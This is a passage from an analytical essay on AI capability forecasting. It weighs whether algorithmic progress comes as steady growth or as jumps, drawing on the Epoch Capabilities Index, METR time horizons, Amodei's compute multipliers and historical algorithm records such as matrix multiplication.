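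Recent models can do a surprising amount without writing out their reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra this way and found that it succeeded about half the time on tasks that probably take a person 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because the model had nearly reached the top of the test. The same researchers had predicted that such models would pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

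On a different set of tasks, o1 had reached about 39 minutes in December 2024 with written reasoning. The comparison is loose, and GPT-6 Astra's own reasoning training may have improved its immediate answers. But the comparison suggests that better models can eventually do tasks of this length without written steps.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Single benchmarks are poor tools for detecting a break, because each one covers only a few years before models reach the top. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines dozens of them. The formula behind it comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*:

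score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α × (C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how quickly scores rise as capability increases. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The researchers fitted all the values of C, D and α jointly to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. This puts models on one scale even if they were evaluated on different benchmarks, as long as enough of the benchmarks overlap. The published index rescales C so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

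The formula includes neither dates nor compute, so it doesn't force the scores to follow a trend. The paper drew a single straight line through the models that were the best when they were released.

Epoch AI later tested whether two lines joined at a single point would fit better than one, using 17 record-holding models from December 2021 to December 2025. In the best fit, the index rose by 8.3 points a year until April 2024 and by 15.5 points a year after that. The second slope was 1.85 times the first, with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 3.1. When Epoch AI resampled the data, two lines fit better than one in 80% to 90% of cases, depending on the penalty for extra complexity.

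The timing makes it hard to attribute the change to reasoning training. The 90% interval for the date of the change runs from March 2023 to August 2024, so it ends before OpenAI released o1-preview.

A jump could explain the early date. In a later analysis of data up to September 2026, Epoch AI fitted separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, without requiring them to meet. The index rose by about 6 points a year for non-reasoning models and 14 for reasoning models. When o1-preview came out, the reasoning line was already 4.7 points above the other, about nine months of progress at the old pace. Extended backwards, the lines cross in early February 2024. A method that requires the lines to meet would therefore tend to put the change several months too early.

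Pairs of related models also point to a jump. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 less than a month later, building both on the same pretrained model. V3 scores 133.1 and R1 scores 139.7, and their 90% intervals don't overlap. The difference equals about one year's progress at the old pace. The comparison is imperfect because DeepSeek trained V3 partly on the outputs of an early version of R1, which probably makes the difference too small, and because R1 also had some further training of other kinds.

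Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the pattern more broadly by fitting eight types of curve to the early part of four data series and comparing how well each type predicted the following six months. On three of the series (the ECI, a mathematics index and METR's time horizon), separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models did best overall. Reasoning models showed both a one-time jump and a slope two to three times as steep.

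However, several smoothly accelerating curves fit each series nearly as well. The data are therefore stronger evidence of faster progress than of a sudden break.

The fourth series, WeirdML V2, tests whether models can write working code for unusual machine-learning problems in five attempts without outside tools. A single straight line fitted the data best. Reasoning training may not have targeted this kind of work. The series also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change in the trend would be easy to miss.

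The steeper slope has lasted so far. Epoch AI's reasoning line, fitted to record-holders up to June 2026, predicted a score of about 166 for mid-September, with a 90% range of roughly 162 to 171. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 that month. The old line would have reached only about 145. One correct prediction three months ahead is a weak test, but a single jump in 2024 followed by a return to the old pace would have left the score far lower.

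A point on the ECI doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of useful ability, though. The distance between scores depends on the formula and on which benchmarks Epoch AI includes. If newer benchmarks contain more of the mathematics and programming that developers train for, scores could start rising faster without a similar speedup in other work.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress in human working time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines a model's time horizon as the time humans typically take to complete tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The time horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the AI works on them.

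As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays skilled people to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each model on the tasks and fits a curve:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b × log t)))

Here t is the human time, and a and b are fitted separately for each model. The time horizon is the value of t at which the probability of success is 50%, which occurs when log t equals a/b. A model with a two-hour horizon can be much more reliable on some two-hour tasks than on others. GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near that length and always failed on another third.

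These are some of METR's estimates:

| Model | Release | Time horizon | Uncertainty range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 7 minutes | 3 to 12 minutes |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 22 minutes | 12 to 41 minutes |
| GPT-4o, latest version | November 2024 | 9 minutes | 4 to 18 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 39 minutes | 18 to 84 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 91 minutes | 46 to 163 minutes |
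| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 137 minutes | 67 to 271 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or 3.3× a year. Epoch AI looked for a change of slope and found that growth sped up by 40% around October 2024, just after the release of o1-preview. Dror Poleg's chart of METR's results, with data up to April 2026, gives a doubling time of about 188 days over the whole period and 129 days since 2023. The shorter doubling time is equivalent to about 7× a year, but it covers a period that starts more than a year before the first reasoning models, so it doesn't isolate their effect.

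The choice of tasks also affects the result. In January 2026 METR added longer tasks and removed some flawed ones. This cut the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, or about 26% faster growth, without any change in the models. That difference is more than half the size of the 40% speed-up.

Uncertainty about how long the tasks take people seems to matter less. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for failed human attempts and for tasks that few people had tried. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, although a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which could affect the doubling time.

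The jump at o1 may be smaller than it looks. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30 minutes. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Most of the increase from GPT-4o's 9 minutes to o1's 39 is within this easier range.

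That can't explain the growth since then, because difficulty rises almost steadily above 30 minutes. If anything, the easy stretch should have made the older models' horizons grow faster. Fithian's result therefore weakens the evidence for a large jump but has little effect on the evidence for a steeper slope.

METR's latest time horizon estimates are very uncertain because it has few tasks long enough to challenge the best models. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026) explains that the tests included only 19 software tasks longer than 8 hours, and that the model had solved 14 of them at least once. In May, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

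METR has since extended its tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (November 2026) concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites the news site The Information and reports that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows roughly 10× a year. This rate fits the earlier figures, since going from 39 minutes in December 2024 to 40 hours in September 2026 takes about six doublings in 21 months. But Faisal reports that the models still fall short of people on work that depends on judgement.

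### Better methods or more spending?

More pretraining compute doesn't seem to explain the change. Training compute had been growing by about 5× a year since 2020, well before reasoning models appeared. GPT-4.5, OpenAI's large non-reasoning model of February 2025, scored 137.6 on the ECI. GPT-5 came out six months later and scored 150, although Epoch AI estimates that it used less training compute.

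Reinforcement learning is a more likely source. It was a small part of the training budget at first, so developers could increase it very quickly. Suppose pretraining uses 100 units of compute and reinforcement learning uses 1. Ten times as much reinforcement learning raises the total from 101 to 110, and a hundred times as much raises it only to 200, but the next tenfold increase would bring it to 1,100. Developers may already have used up much of the growth that adds little to total compute. Epoch AI's rough estimates put reinforcement learning at about 10% of pretraining compute for o3, and at somewhere between 10% and 100% for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025.

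If the steeper slope came mainly from this expansion, progress should slow once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of the budget. Genewein and colleagues say that post-training compute has already begun to match and overtake pretraining. The ECI and METR figures from autumn 2026 show no slowdown yet. Either the returns to reinforcement learning are holding up as its compute use grows, or other improvements are now sustaining the pace.

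Public data can't separate these causes. As Epoch AI points out, developers began to use more reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and more compute per answer within the same few months. Researchers could separate them by training models from the same starting point with different amounts of reinforcement learning, then testing each at several answer lengths. The leading companies could do this, but outsiders mostly have to compare finished products that differ in many other ways.

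A rough calculation shows why forecasters shouldn't count the whole speed-up as efficiency. Before reasoning models, physical training compute grew 5× a year and efficiency grew 2.83×, so effective compute grew about 14× a year. If ECI points rise in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute, the newer line, which is about 2.2 times as steep, would require effective compute to grow by 14 to the power of 2.2, or about 330× a year. If physical training compute still grows 5× a year, the efficiency rate would have jumped from 2.83× to about 66× a year.

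A jump that large is hard to believe. The calculation counts gains from longer answers, which take more compute to generate, as improvements in efficiency, along with any gains from developers focusing on the kinds of problems in the benchmarks. It also assumes that compute used for reinforcement learning raises scores no faster than the same amount used for pretraining, which was probably false while reinforcement learning could still be expanded with little compute.

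## Can a series of jumps add up to a steady rate?

A series of jumps can add up to a steady rate if there are many of them, they are mostly independent, and they arrive at a stable average pace. This is the main reply to the objection, but it is weaker when the jumps are larger. If efficiency grows threefold a year through steps of 1.2×, a ten-year forecast will typically be off by a factor of about 4. With tenfold steps, the typical error is a factor of about 150. Ordinary improvements to AI training look closer to the first case, but changes as large as the transformer have been too rare to average out.

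### The arithmetic of jumps

Efficiency gains multiply, so their logarithms add. Steps of 1.2×, 1.2× and 10× give a total of 14.4×, and ln 1.2 + ln 1.2 + ln 10 = ln 14.4. A sum of many independent random amounts varies little relative to its size, so the logarithms of a long series of jumps can have a fairly predictable total.

The following calculation is an illustration, not a published estimate. Suppose that every innovation multiplies efficiency by the same factor s, and that innovations arrive at random, independently of each other, at an average of λ a year. After T years, the logarithm of the total gain has:

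average = λ × T × ln s

variance = λ × T × (ln s)²

For efficiency to grow threefold a year on average, λ × ln s must equal ln 3. The variance is then T × ln 3 × ln s, so larger steps make the total less predictable even though the average stays the same. The actual gain falls within a factor of e^σ of the average roughly two-thirds of the time, where σ is the standard deviation, the square root of the variance.

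| Size of every step | Average wait | Chance of none in three years | Typical error after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2× | 2 months | 1 in 70 million | 4× |
| 2× | 7.6 months | 0.9% | 16× |
| 10× | 2.1 years | 24% | 150× |
| 1,000× | 6.3 years | 62% | 6,000× |

Every row has the same average growth, about 59,000-fold in ten years. With tenfold steps, though, the ten-year gain has a 15% chance of being 100-fold or less and a 20% chance of being ten million-fold or more. At the average pace, a 4× error equals about 1.3 years of progress, and a 150× error equals about 4.6 years.

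Over longer periods, the jumps average out to a more predictable rate, but the total becomes harder to predict. With tenfold steps, the average rate over ten years would typically fall between 1.8× and 5× a year. Over thirty years, that range would narrow to between 2.2× and 4×, but the typical error in the total would grow from 150× to about 6,000×.

A forecaster also has to estimate the rate from a limited past. If steps are tenfold, the years from 2012 to 2023 would contain only about five of them, and a lucky or unlucky run would distort the estimated rate even if researchers could measure efficiency perfectly. Including this uncertainty raises the typical error in a ten-year forecast from 150× to about 1,000×. With steps of 1.2×, the error rises only from 4× to 7×.

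### When jumps don't average out

The table assumes that one innovation doesn't make another more likely. In practice, one new idea often leads to several more. If steps of 1.2× always came in groups of five, each group would act like a single step of 2.5×, and the typical ten-year error would rise from 4× to about 24×. Three tenfold steps that always came together would match the table's last row. If companies instead put more effort into research whenever progress stalled, the steps would be more evenly spaced than in the table, and the errors would be smaller.

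Very large, rare steps cause a different problem, because the historical record may not include one. If steps of 1,000× arrive every 6.3 years on average, an eleven-year record has a 17% chance of containing none. A forecaster using a record with none would conclude that efficiency wasn't growing.

Gains of very different sizes can still average out to a steady rate. If the chance of a gain larger than x falls as a power of x, occasional gains will be enormous, but the logarithms of the gains will have a finite variance, so their long-run average will converge. Averaging fails if the logarithms themselves vary so widely that one step can outweigh all the others combined.

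Exhaustion matters more than either of these because it changes the average itself. Suppose efficiency is growing threefold a year now, but the supply of ideas halves every five years. The gain over ten years would then be about 380×, instead of the 59,000× that a steady rate would give, and the total gain would never exceed about 2,800×. Researchers could not predict this slowdown by averaging past jumps.

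The gains also have to multiply. Gundlach and colleagues found that the gains from the transformer's later components overlapped, so a forecast based on each component's separate gain would be too high.

### The sizes that Amodei reports

Outsiders rarely see the gains from individual innovations inside AI companies, but Dario Amodei describes them in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He calls these innovations compute multipliers and says they are often 1.2×, sometimes 2× and rarely 10×, but he doesn't give numbers for how often each size occurs.

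A mixture could have a tenfold step every five years, a twofold step every two years, and about 1.6 steps of 1.2× a year, which together average threefold growth a year. The typical ten-year error would be about 40×. The tenfold steps would supply 42% of the average growth but 78% of the variance. The small gains would keep efficiency rising between the large ones but do little to make the total predictable.

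Amodei guesses that all these gains together now come to about 4× a year, up from the 1.68× that his team published in 2020. The earlier figure matches Hernandez and Brown's 16-month doubling time for image classifiers. He uses the newer one to argue that DeepSeek-V3, whose low training cost surprised many people, was an ordinary result. A year of progress would cut the cost about fourfold, and he judged V3 to be about a factor of 2 behind the leading American models, so a cost eight times lower than a year earlier would have been on trend. On this view, what looks like a breakthrough may just be the first point on the trend that outsiders noticed.

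Amodei puts reasoning training in a separate category from the multipliers, "shifting the paradigm", in which developers begin to scale up a new kind of training. He said in January 2025 that spending on this new stage was still so low that going from $0.1 million to $1 million brought huge gains. So although he defends the steady rate, he doesn't claim that averaging covers every kind of breakthrough.

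Steven Byrnes doubts that the multipliers add up to as much as Amodei suggests. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that three tenfold gains alone would make 1,000×, and argues that Amodei's description implies at least 3,000× over seven years. Byrnes suspects that some of this is double-counting. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' theoretical speed, then buys more chips, and the extra communication between them cuts this to 40%. If its engineers restore it to 60%, they have achieved a 1.5× gain, but the company is no more efficient than before it bought the chips. A forecaster who also counts the extra chips would count the gain twice.

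Published utilisation figures give this argument some support. A commenter on Byrnes's post collected them for five large training runs between 2019 and 2025, and they ranged only from 30% to about 55%, with no steady rise. Engineers did a lot of work in those years, but much of it prevented losses as the systems grew. A series of 1.2× gains can't add up to a steady growth rate if the gains mostly cancel losses elsewhere.

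Another commenter objected that Amodei gave 4× as the current rate, not as the average for the past seven years. That weakens Byrnes's calculation. Still, Byrnes would be surprised if progress were much faster now, since there were presumably more easy improvements left to find in 2020.

### Better data as a source of small steps

Gains in algorithmic efficiency may come in smaller steps than a list of famous inventions suggests if much of the improvement comes from better training data. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argues that few recent algorithmic changes had a massive effect, with reasoning training the main exception. He points to Qwen3, a 2025 Chinese model that uses nearly the same design and training setup as Meta's Llama 2 of 2023 but performs far better, and he credits the data for the difference. Companies improve data by paying experts to write questions and answers, generating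 examples with other models and building practice environments, all of which depend more on steady spending than on rare insights.

Millidge proposed testing the idea by training old and new designs on old and new data. Patel and Han ran an experiment of this kind and found gains of 12× from data and 3.7× from methods, or about 1.5× and 1.24× a year.

They also found that the two kinds of improvement were mostly independent. Adding the effect of the data to the effect of the recipe explained 88% of the variation in benchmark scores. But the two gains don't seem to multiply fully when expressed as compute. Their product is 44×, while the measured gain from changing both together was about 15× over the six years (1.57× a year). Noise in the scores might explain part of the difference.

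Progress was uneven from year to year. The Pile is newer than GPT-2's training set, but models trained on it scored worse than models trained on an open copy of that set. The Pile includes patents, computer code and parliamentary proceedings, which probably do little to help models answer the tests' mostly multiple-choice questions. Different tests could have reversed the order, so a period of apparently flat progress may sometimes reflect the choice of tests.

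The rate of 1.57× a year is well below the usual 3×. Patel and Han used the same method of splitting text into tokens and the same maximum text length for every model, so they left out improvements in both. They also trained only small models, which would miss gains that grow with scale. They used one recipe and one text collection per year, too few to show whether the steps within each year were large or small.

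Nanochat, a public project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, covers the same period. Karpathy set out to match GPT-2's average score on 22 tests as cheaply as possible. According to his figures, quoted in Willison (2026), OpenAI spent about $43,000 on training GPT-2 in 2019, and by January 2026 nanochat did better for about $73. The cost fell roughly 600-fold in seven years, or 2.5× a year.

This is a fall in cost, so it includes cheaper hardware. Byrnes offers a rough breakdown:

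| Source | Saving |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6× |
| Better learning algorithms | 5× |
| Better use of the hardware | 2.5× |
| Better data | 8× |
| Total | 600× |

Without the hardware, the saving is about 100×, or 1.9× a year. Counting only algorithms and data gives 40×, or 1.7× a year, close to Patel and Han's joint rate. The agreement is weak evidence, because Byrnes chose the numbers as a plausible way to reach 600 and didn't test them separately.

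The project's later progress does show individual steps. Between late January and early March 2026, contributors cut the training time from 3.04 hours to 2.02 in three steps. Using less precise arithmetic for some calculations, along with other small changes, made training about 4% faster. Processing more text before each parameter update added another 5%, and switching to a better dataset added 37%. These gains roughly fit the pattern Amodei describes, though they don't include the rare tenfold gain. Five weeks of progress on a single small project is also a very short record.

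### Older records in computing

Other areas of computing have much longer records. One of the smoothest comes from mixed-integer programming, which finds the best solution to problems, such as scheduling deliveries, in which some quantities must be whole numbers. Hernandez and Brown plotted the speed of successive commercial programs on 1,892 problems, using fixed hardware. Speed doubled about every 13 months for 21 years.

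They attribute the smoothness partly to the number of problems in the benchmark. A new technique might solve one problem a thousand times faster and leave another unchanged, but the total time for all of them falls more steadily. The head of one of the software companies designed the benchmark and had an incentive to show rapid progress. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015) cites a similar figure, a 780,000-fold speed-up from software between 1991 and 2015, and about 570,000-fold from hardware over nearly the same period. It attributes the software gain to several improvements, including better ways to simplify a problem before solving it and better rules for searching through possible solutions.

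Linear programming, the simpler version without whole-number requirements, shows that rapid gains can run out. Ho and colleagues cite a speed-up of more than 1,000× between 1988 and 1995, or about 2.7× a year, but only 9× from about 2001 to 2020, or about 12% a year. A forecaster who extended the earlier rate over the later period would have predicted a speed-up of more than 100 million×.

The two estimates use different programs and problems, and comparing speeds can miss problems that the older software couldn't solve. In one recent benchmark, 62% of the problems once took more than a day and now take 104 seconds on average, at least an 800-fold improvement. Even so, it's hard to see how the choice of problems could explain a gap between 9 and 100 million.

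SAT solvers take a logical formula and search for a combination of true and false values that makes it true. In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) ran modern solvers on twenty-year-old computers and old solvers on modern ones. The modern solvers on old computers did about as well as the old solvers on modern computers, so better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware. Because the experiment compared only two dates, it can't show whether progress between them was smooth.

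Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, found that improvements in these fields tended to be incremental and fairly smooth over periods of years. In competitions from 2007 to 2011, SAT solvers improved by 5% to 15% a year, depending on the type of problem, but the gains on particular problems varied widely. Chess programs gained about 50 rating points a year for four decades, and Go programs gained about one stone (a unit of playing strength) a year for three decades.

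These results include gains from hardware as well as algorithms, and people tend to keep records in fields where progress is fast and easy to measure. The Go record also ends before AlphaGo.

Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, found a much jumpier pattern. They reviewed 57 textbooks and more than 1,100 research papers and identified 113 families of algorithms, each solving one well-defined problem. After the original algorithm, the average family had only 1.44 improvements. Nearly half the families barely improved, while 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year on average.

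One of their examples shows how improvements can cluster. The problem is to arrange data in a tree so that the items people look up most often are quickest to find. The simplest method takes a number of steps that grows exponentially with the amount of data. In 1971 Donald Knuth reduced this to the cube of the amount of data, and in the same year two other researchers reduced it to only slightly more than the amount itself. Nobody has found a faster exact method since. An average rate of progress, however well it summed up the whole history, would have been useless for forecasting progress after 1971.

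Sherry and Thompson's method makes progress look jumpier than it was for users. They counted an algorithm as an improvement only if it changed how the number of steps grows with the size of the problem. A program that runs 20% faster on every problem wouldn't count, yet most of the small gains in AI training are of that kind. Their results also depend on problem size, with the median algorithm family improving by 6% a year for problems with a thousand items and by 28% a year for problems with a billion.

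The smooth records differ from the jumpy ones largely because they combine more techniques and problems. A commercial solver combines dozens of techniques, and its benchmark includes hundreds of problems. Each of Sherry and Thompson's families covers one problem and has very few improvements. Training a language model is more like the solver, because it combines many techniques and the model has to perform many tasks.

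### The matrix multiplication record

Matrix multiplication, which takes up most of the computation in a neural network, shows that a run of small improvements can be a poor predictor of the next one. Multiplying two n-by-n grids of numbers by the schoolbook method takes about n³ operations, and mathematicians wanted to know how low that exponent could go.

According to Quanta Magazine's *Mathematicians Inch Closer to Matrix Multiplication Goal* (2021), Volker Strassen reportedly set out in 1969 to prove that multiplying two 2-by-2 grids requires eight multiplications, but found a way to do it with seven. Splitting larger grids into four blocks and applying the same method repeatedly lowers the exponent to log₂ 7, or about 2.81.

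Later progress was much slower. *A Refined Laser Method and Faster Matrix Multiplication* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2024) reports that every improvement since 1986 used a single technique, the laser method. The record exponent was 2.37287 in 2014 and had fallen only to 2.371339 by August 2026, according to *Matrix Multiplication*, an entry in an online catalogue of open problems. Even broad generalisations of the laser method couldn't go below about 2.31, according to the same entry.

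In October 2026 an OpenAI model lowered the exponent of matrix multiplication to 9/4, or 2.25. *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) explained the method later that month. In November, according to *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026), OpenAI released a proof, partly checked by computer, that no lower exponent is possible. Most researchers had expected the lowest possible exponent to be 2.

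The October step was about 80 times as large as all the progress since 2014. A line through the records of that period would have taken more than 800 years to reach 9/4. The November proof shows that no further step is possible. So a decade of smooth progress was followed by a large jump and then a hard limit, and a forecaster could not have predicted either from the earlier records.

This is an extreme case, because the exponent is a single number with nothing to average over. It also had little practical effect. Sherry and Thompson knew of no working program that used the 1990 record-holder or its successors, because those methods are worthwhile only for impossibly large grids. Language model training has no known limit as exact as 9/4, though gains from better use of hardware have a ceiling.

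### Hanson, Yudkowsky and historical jumps

The same disagreement was behind a 2008 debate on the blog Overcoming Bias, in which the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about whether innovation in AI would be lumpy. Hanson expected AI to advance as most technologies do, through many modest innovations by many teams, with few gains large enough to put one team far ahead. Yudkowsky thought a few deep insights could matter much more, and that one project might use them to overtake everyone else. He pointed to human evolution, where fairly small changes to the brains of apes produced abilities that no other animal has.

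Hanson's view is closer to the table's 1.2× row, and Yudkowsky's is closer to the 10× and 1,000× rows. The past decade fits Hanson's view better in that progress took enormous computing power and several companies stayed close together. It fits Yudkowsky's better in that the transformer alone may account for most of the measured gain in pretraining.

Hanson has also suggested why algorithms might improve steadily. In Overcoming Bias' *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms?*, he considers whether researchers might always have plenty of decent ideas but be unable to explore most of them on existing computers. As hardware improves, they can test more ideas, and some turn out to work. He notes that this explanation can be tested, because chips had stopped getting much faster at doing one calculation after another but kept getting better at doing many at once. If he is right, algorithms that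 use many simultaneous calculations should have kept improving while progress on others slowed.

If Hanson is right, steady growth in computing power would make discoveries arrive at a steady average pace, even though nobody could predict what the next one would be. But the rate of efficiency gains would then depend on hardware, so slower growth in computing power would also slow the search for better algorithms. A forecast that treats the two as independent would underestimate the combined slowdown.

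AI Impacts, a research group, looked for sudden jumps in the history of technology and published its results in 2020. It measured each jump by how many years the previous trend would have taken to achieve as much. It found ten clear cases worth more than a century of progress, including the first nuclear weapons, and 53 that were smaller or less certain. The researchers chose many of the trends because someone had suggested that they contained a jump, so these numbers don't show how often jumps happen in a typical technology.

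The study is less relevant to the AI dispute than it might seem, because AI efficiency grows so quickly. At threefold a year, a tenfold breakthrough equals only about two years of progress. Even the 352× gain that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to the transformer equals just over five years. A jump equal to ten years of progress would be about 59,000-fold. Jumps that large could be very rare even if tenfold jumps were common enough to upset a forecast.

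### Which case does AI resemble?

Real histories have steps of different sizes, but an "effective step size" makes each history comparable with the table. It is the average of the logarithms of the steps, with each step weighted by its share of the total logarithmic gain, converted back into a factor. A history is about as unpredictable as one in which every step equals its effective step size.

| History | Effective step size | Typical ten-year error at 3× a year |
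|---|---|---|
| Nanochat, early 2026 | 1.3× | 5× |
| Image classifiers, 2012 to 2019 | 2.7× | 27× |
| The mixture based on Amodei's sizes | 3.4× | 40× |
| Pretraining to 2023, with the transformer as one step | 95× | 1,200× |

These are rough calculations from short records. The image classifier row uses only the five steps in Hernandez and Brown's record, and differences in tuning could have changed some of them by a factor of 2 or more. The last row uses the reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues. It almost certainly exaggerates, because much of the transformer's gain appeared gradually as training runs grew.

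For improvements to an established method, an effective step of roughly 1.3× to 3× seems reasonable. Jumps of that size average out well enough for a yearly rate to be useful over several years, provided the supply of ideas doesn't run low. The linear programming record shows that this supply can't be taken for granted.

Averaging does much less to smooth out changes like the transformer and reasoning training. There have been perhaps two to four of them since 2012, depending on what counts, and their measured sizes vary enormously between tests and baselines. If such changes arrive at random and the true average is three per decade, there is a 22% chance of none in the next five years and a 19% chance of three or more.

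## Could the breakthroughs have been forecast?

Papers published roughly two to five years earlier gave good hints of what the four inventions would be, but it was much harder to predict when each would arrive or how much it would help. Forecasters have also made large errors about the overall trend, though the best-known forecast failed mainly because it assumed too low a rate of efficiency improvement, rather than because it overlooked an invention.

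### Earlier versions of the four inventions

Attention appeared almost three years before the transformer. Earlier translation networks had to compress a whole sentence into one fixed-length summary, and they did badly on long sentences. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) introduced attention, which let the network refer back to individual words. In 2016 four Google researchers built a small attention model without recurrence to predict whether one sentence follows from another. One of them, Jakob Uszkoreit, was also among the eight researchers who introduced the transformer in June 2017.

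RLHF took longer. In June 2017, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues) trained a reward model on people's choices between pairs of short video clips. About 900 comparisons were enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. OpenAI applied the method to GPT-2 in 2019. In 2020, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues) used it to train a 1.3-billion-parameter model whose summaries people preferred to those of a model about ten times as large trained without it. InstructGPT followed in January 2022.

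An early step toward instruction tuning was a 2018 Salesforce project that rewrote ten language tasks as questions for a single model. In Google's 2019 T5 model, each input began with a short description of the task. In September 2021, Google published FLAN, a model trained on tasks written as instructions. OpenAI was already offering customers trial versions of InstructGPT by then, so published papers lagged behind work inside companies.

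*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, March 2022) was an obvious forerunner of reasoning training. It had a model write out its reasoning for many problems, trained the model on the attempts that reached the right answer, and repeated the process. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI, May 2023) used about 800,000 human judgements to train a second model to check each step of a solution. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024.

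These histories make the inventions look more foreseeable than they were, because they leave out ideas that were not widely adopted. In October 2014, a month after the translation paper, DeepMind researchers published the neural Turing machine, which used attention to read from and write to a separate memory. In October 2017, Geoffrey Hinton's team published capsule networks, a new way to recognise objects. Both attracted a lot of interest, but neither became a standard part of language models. A forecaster in 2017 would have needed some way to tell that the transformer was more promising than capsule networks.

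Forecasters may list the right technique and still misjudge its promise. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky (2021) used mixture-of-experts as an example of a technique that could upset long-range forecasts. He said he didn't expect it to go anywhere and wouldn't have mentioned it if he had thought it promising. Mixture-of-experts has since brought severalfold gains over dense models.

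Some people anticipated reasoning training. In June 2023 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that his company's next model would combine language models with some of the strengths of AlphaGo. Noam Brown, who had built poker programs that plan ahead, announced in July 2023 that he was joining OpenAI to make such methods general. He argued that much better answers could justify using 1,000 times as much computation for each one. In *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner suggested that a small amount of reinforcement learning might teach models to correct their own errors and search over possible solutions.

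All three people predicted the next invention well, but they worked, or had recently worked, at the companies developing it. Yudkowsky allows for this in his essay. He thinks only a few leading researchers can predict a specific jump, and he advises everyone else to plan on two years' warning at most. An outsider who had read *STaR* could have named reasoning training as a strong candidate by 2023, but would have found it harder to know that it would matter more than, say, better tools or much larger models.

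### Timing and size

Lists of past breakthroughs are a poor guide to the date of the next one. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* dates the main steps toward current language models to the 1950s (neural networks), 1967 (networks with several layers), 2010 (modern deep learning), 2017 (the transformer), 2022 (RLHF) and 2024 (reasoning at length). The list includes only steps that led to today's models, and recent steps are easier to remember and seem more distinct, so the shrinking gaps at the end (seven, five and two years) are weak evidence of acceleration. A list drawn up in 2016 would probably have included designs that few people use now.

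Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, tried to estimate when a breakthrough might come without identifying what it would be. He asked how much computation people might need to find algorithms as good as the human brain's. He set an upper limit of 10⁴⁵ FLOP, based on physical limits on useful computation during evolution, and estimated that people have used between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ FLOP so far. He then assumed that each further tenfold increase is equally likely to bring success. Total computation might grow 1,000-fold by 2030, which covers three of the remaining 15 to 19 powers of ten, so the chance of success by then is about 16% to 20%. Erdil lowered this to 10% to allow for errors in the model, but thought the true figure was probably higher because developers can make up for worse algorithms with more compute.

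The calculation is useful because it gives an unknown invention a probability instead of leaving it out. But the answer depends almost entirely on the assumption that each power of ten is equally likely, and there is little evidence for or against that.

Earlier results gave only a rough idea of how large the gains would be. The 2020 summarisation result suggested that human feedback improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in model size. InstructGPT later beat a model more than 100 times as large on customers' requests. In *STaR*, a model with 6 billion parameters did about as well on a test of common sense as a GPT-3 model 30 times its size, but Epoch AI estimated o1's gain over GPT-4o on science questions at about 9×. A forecaster who relied on the earlier results would have underestimated the gain from RLHF and overestimated the gain from reasoning training. These comparisons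 are loose because the tests differed in each case.

### Why small tests can hide a large gain

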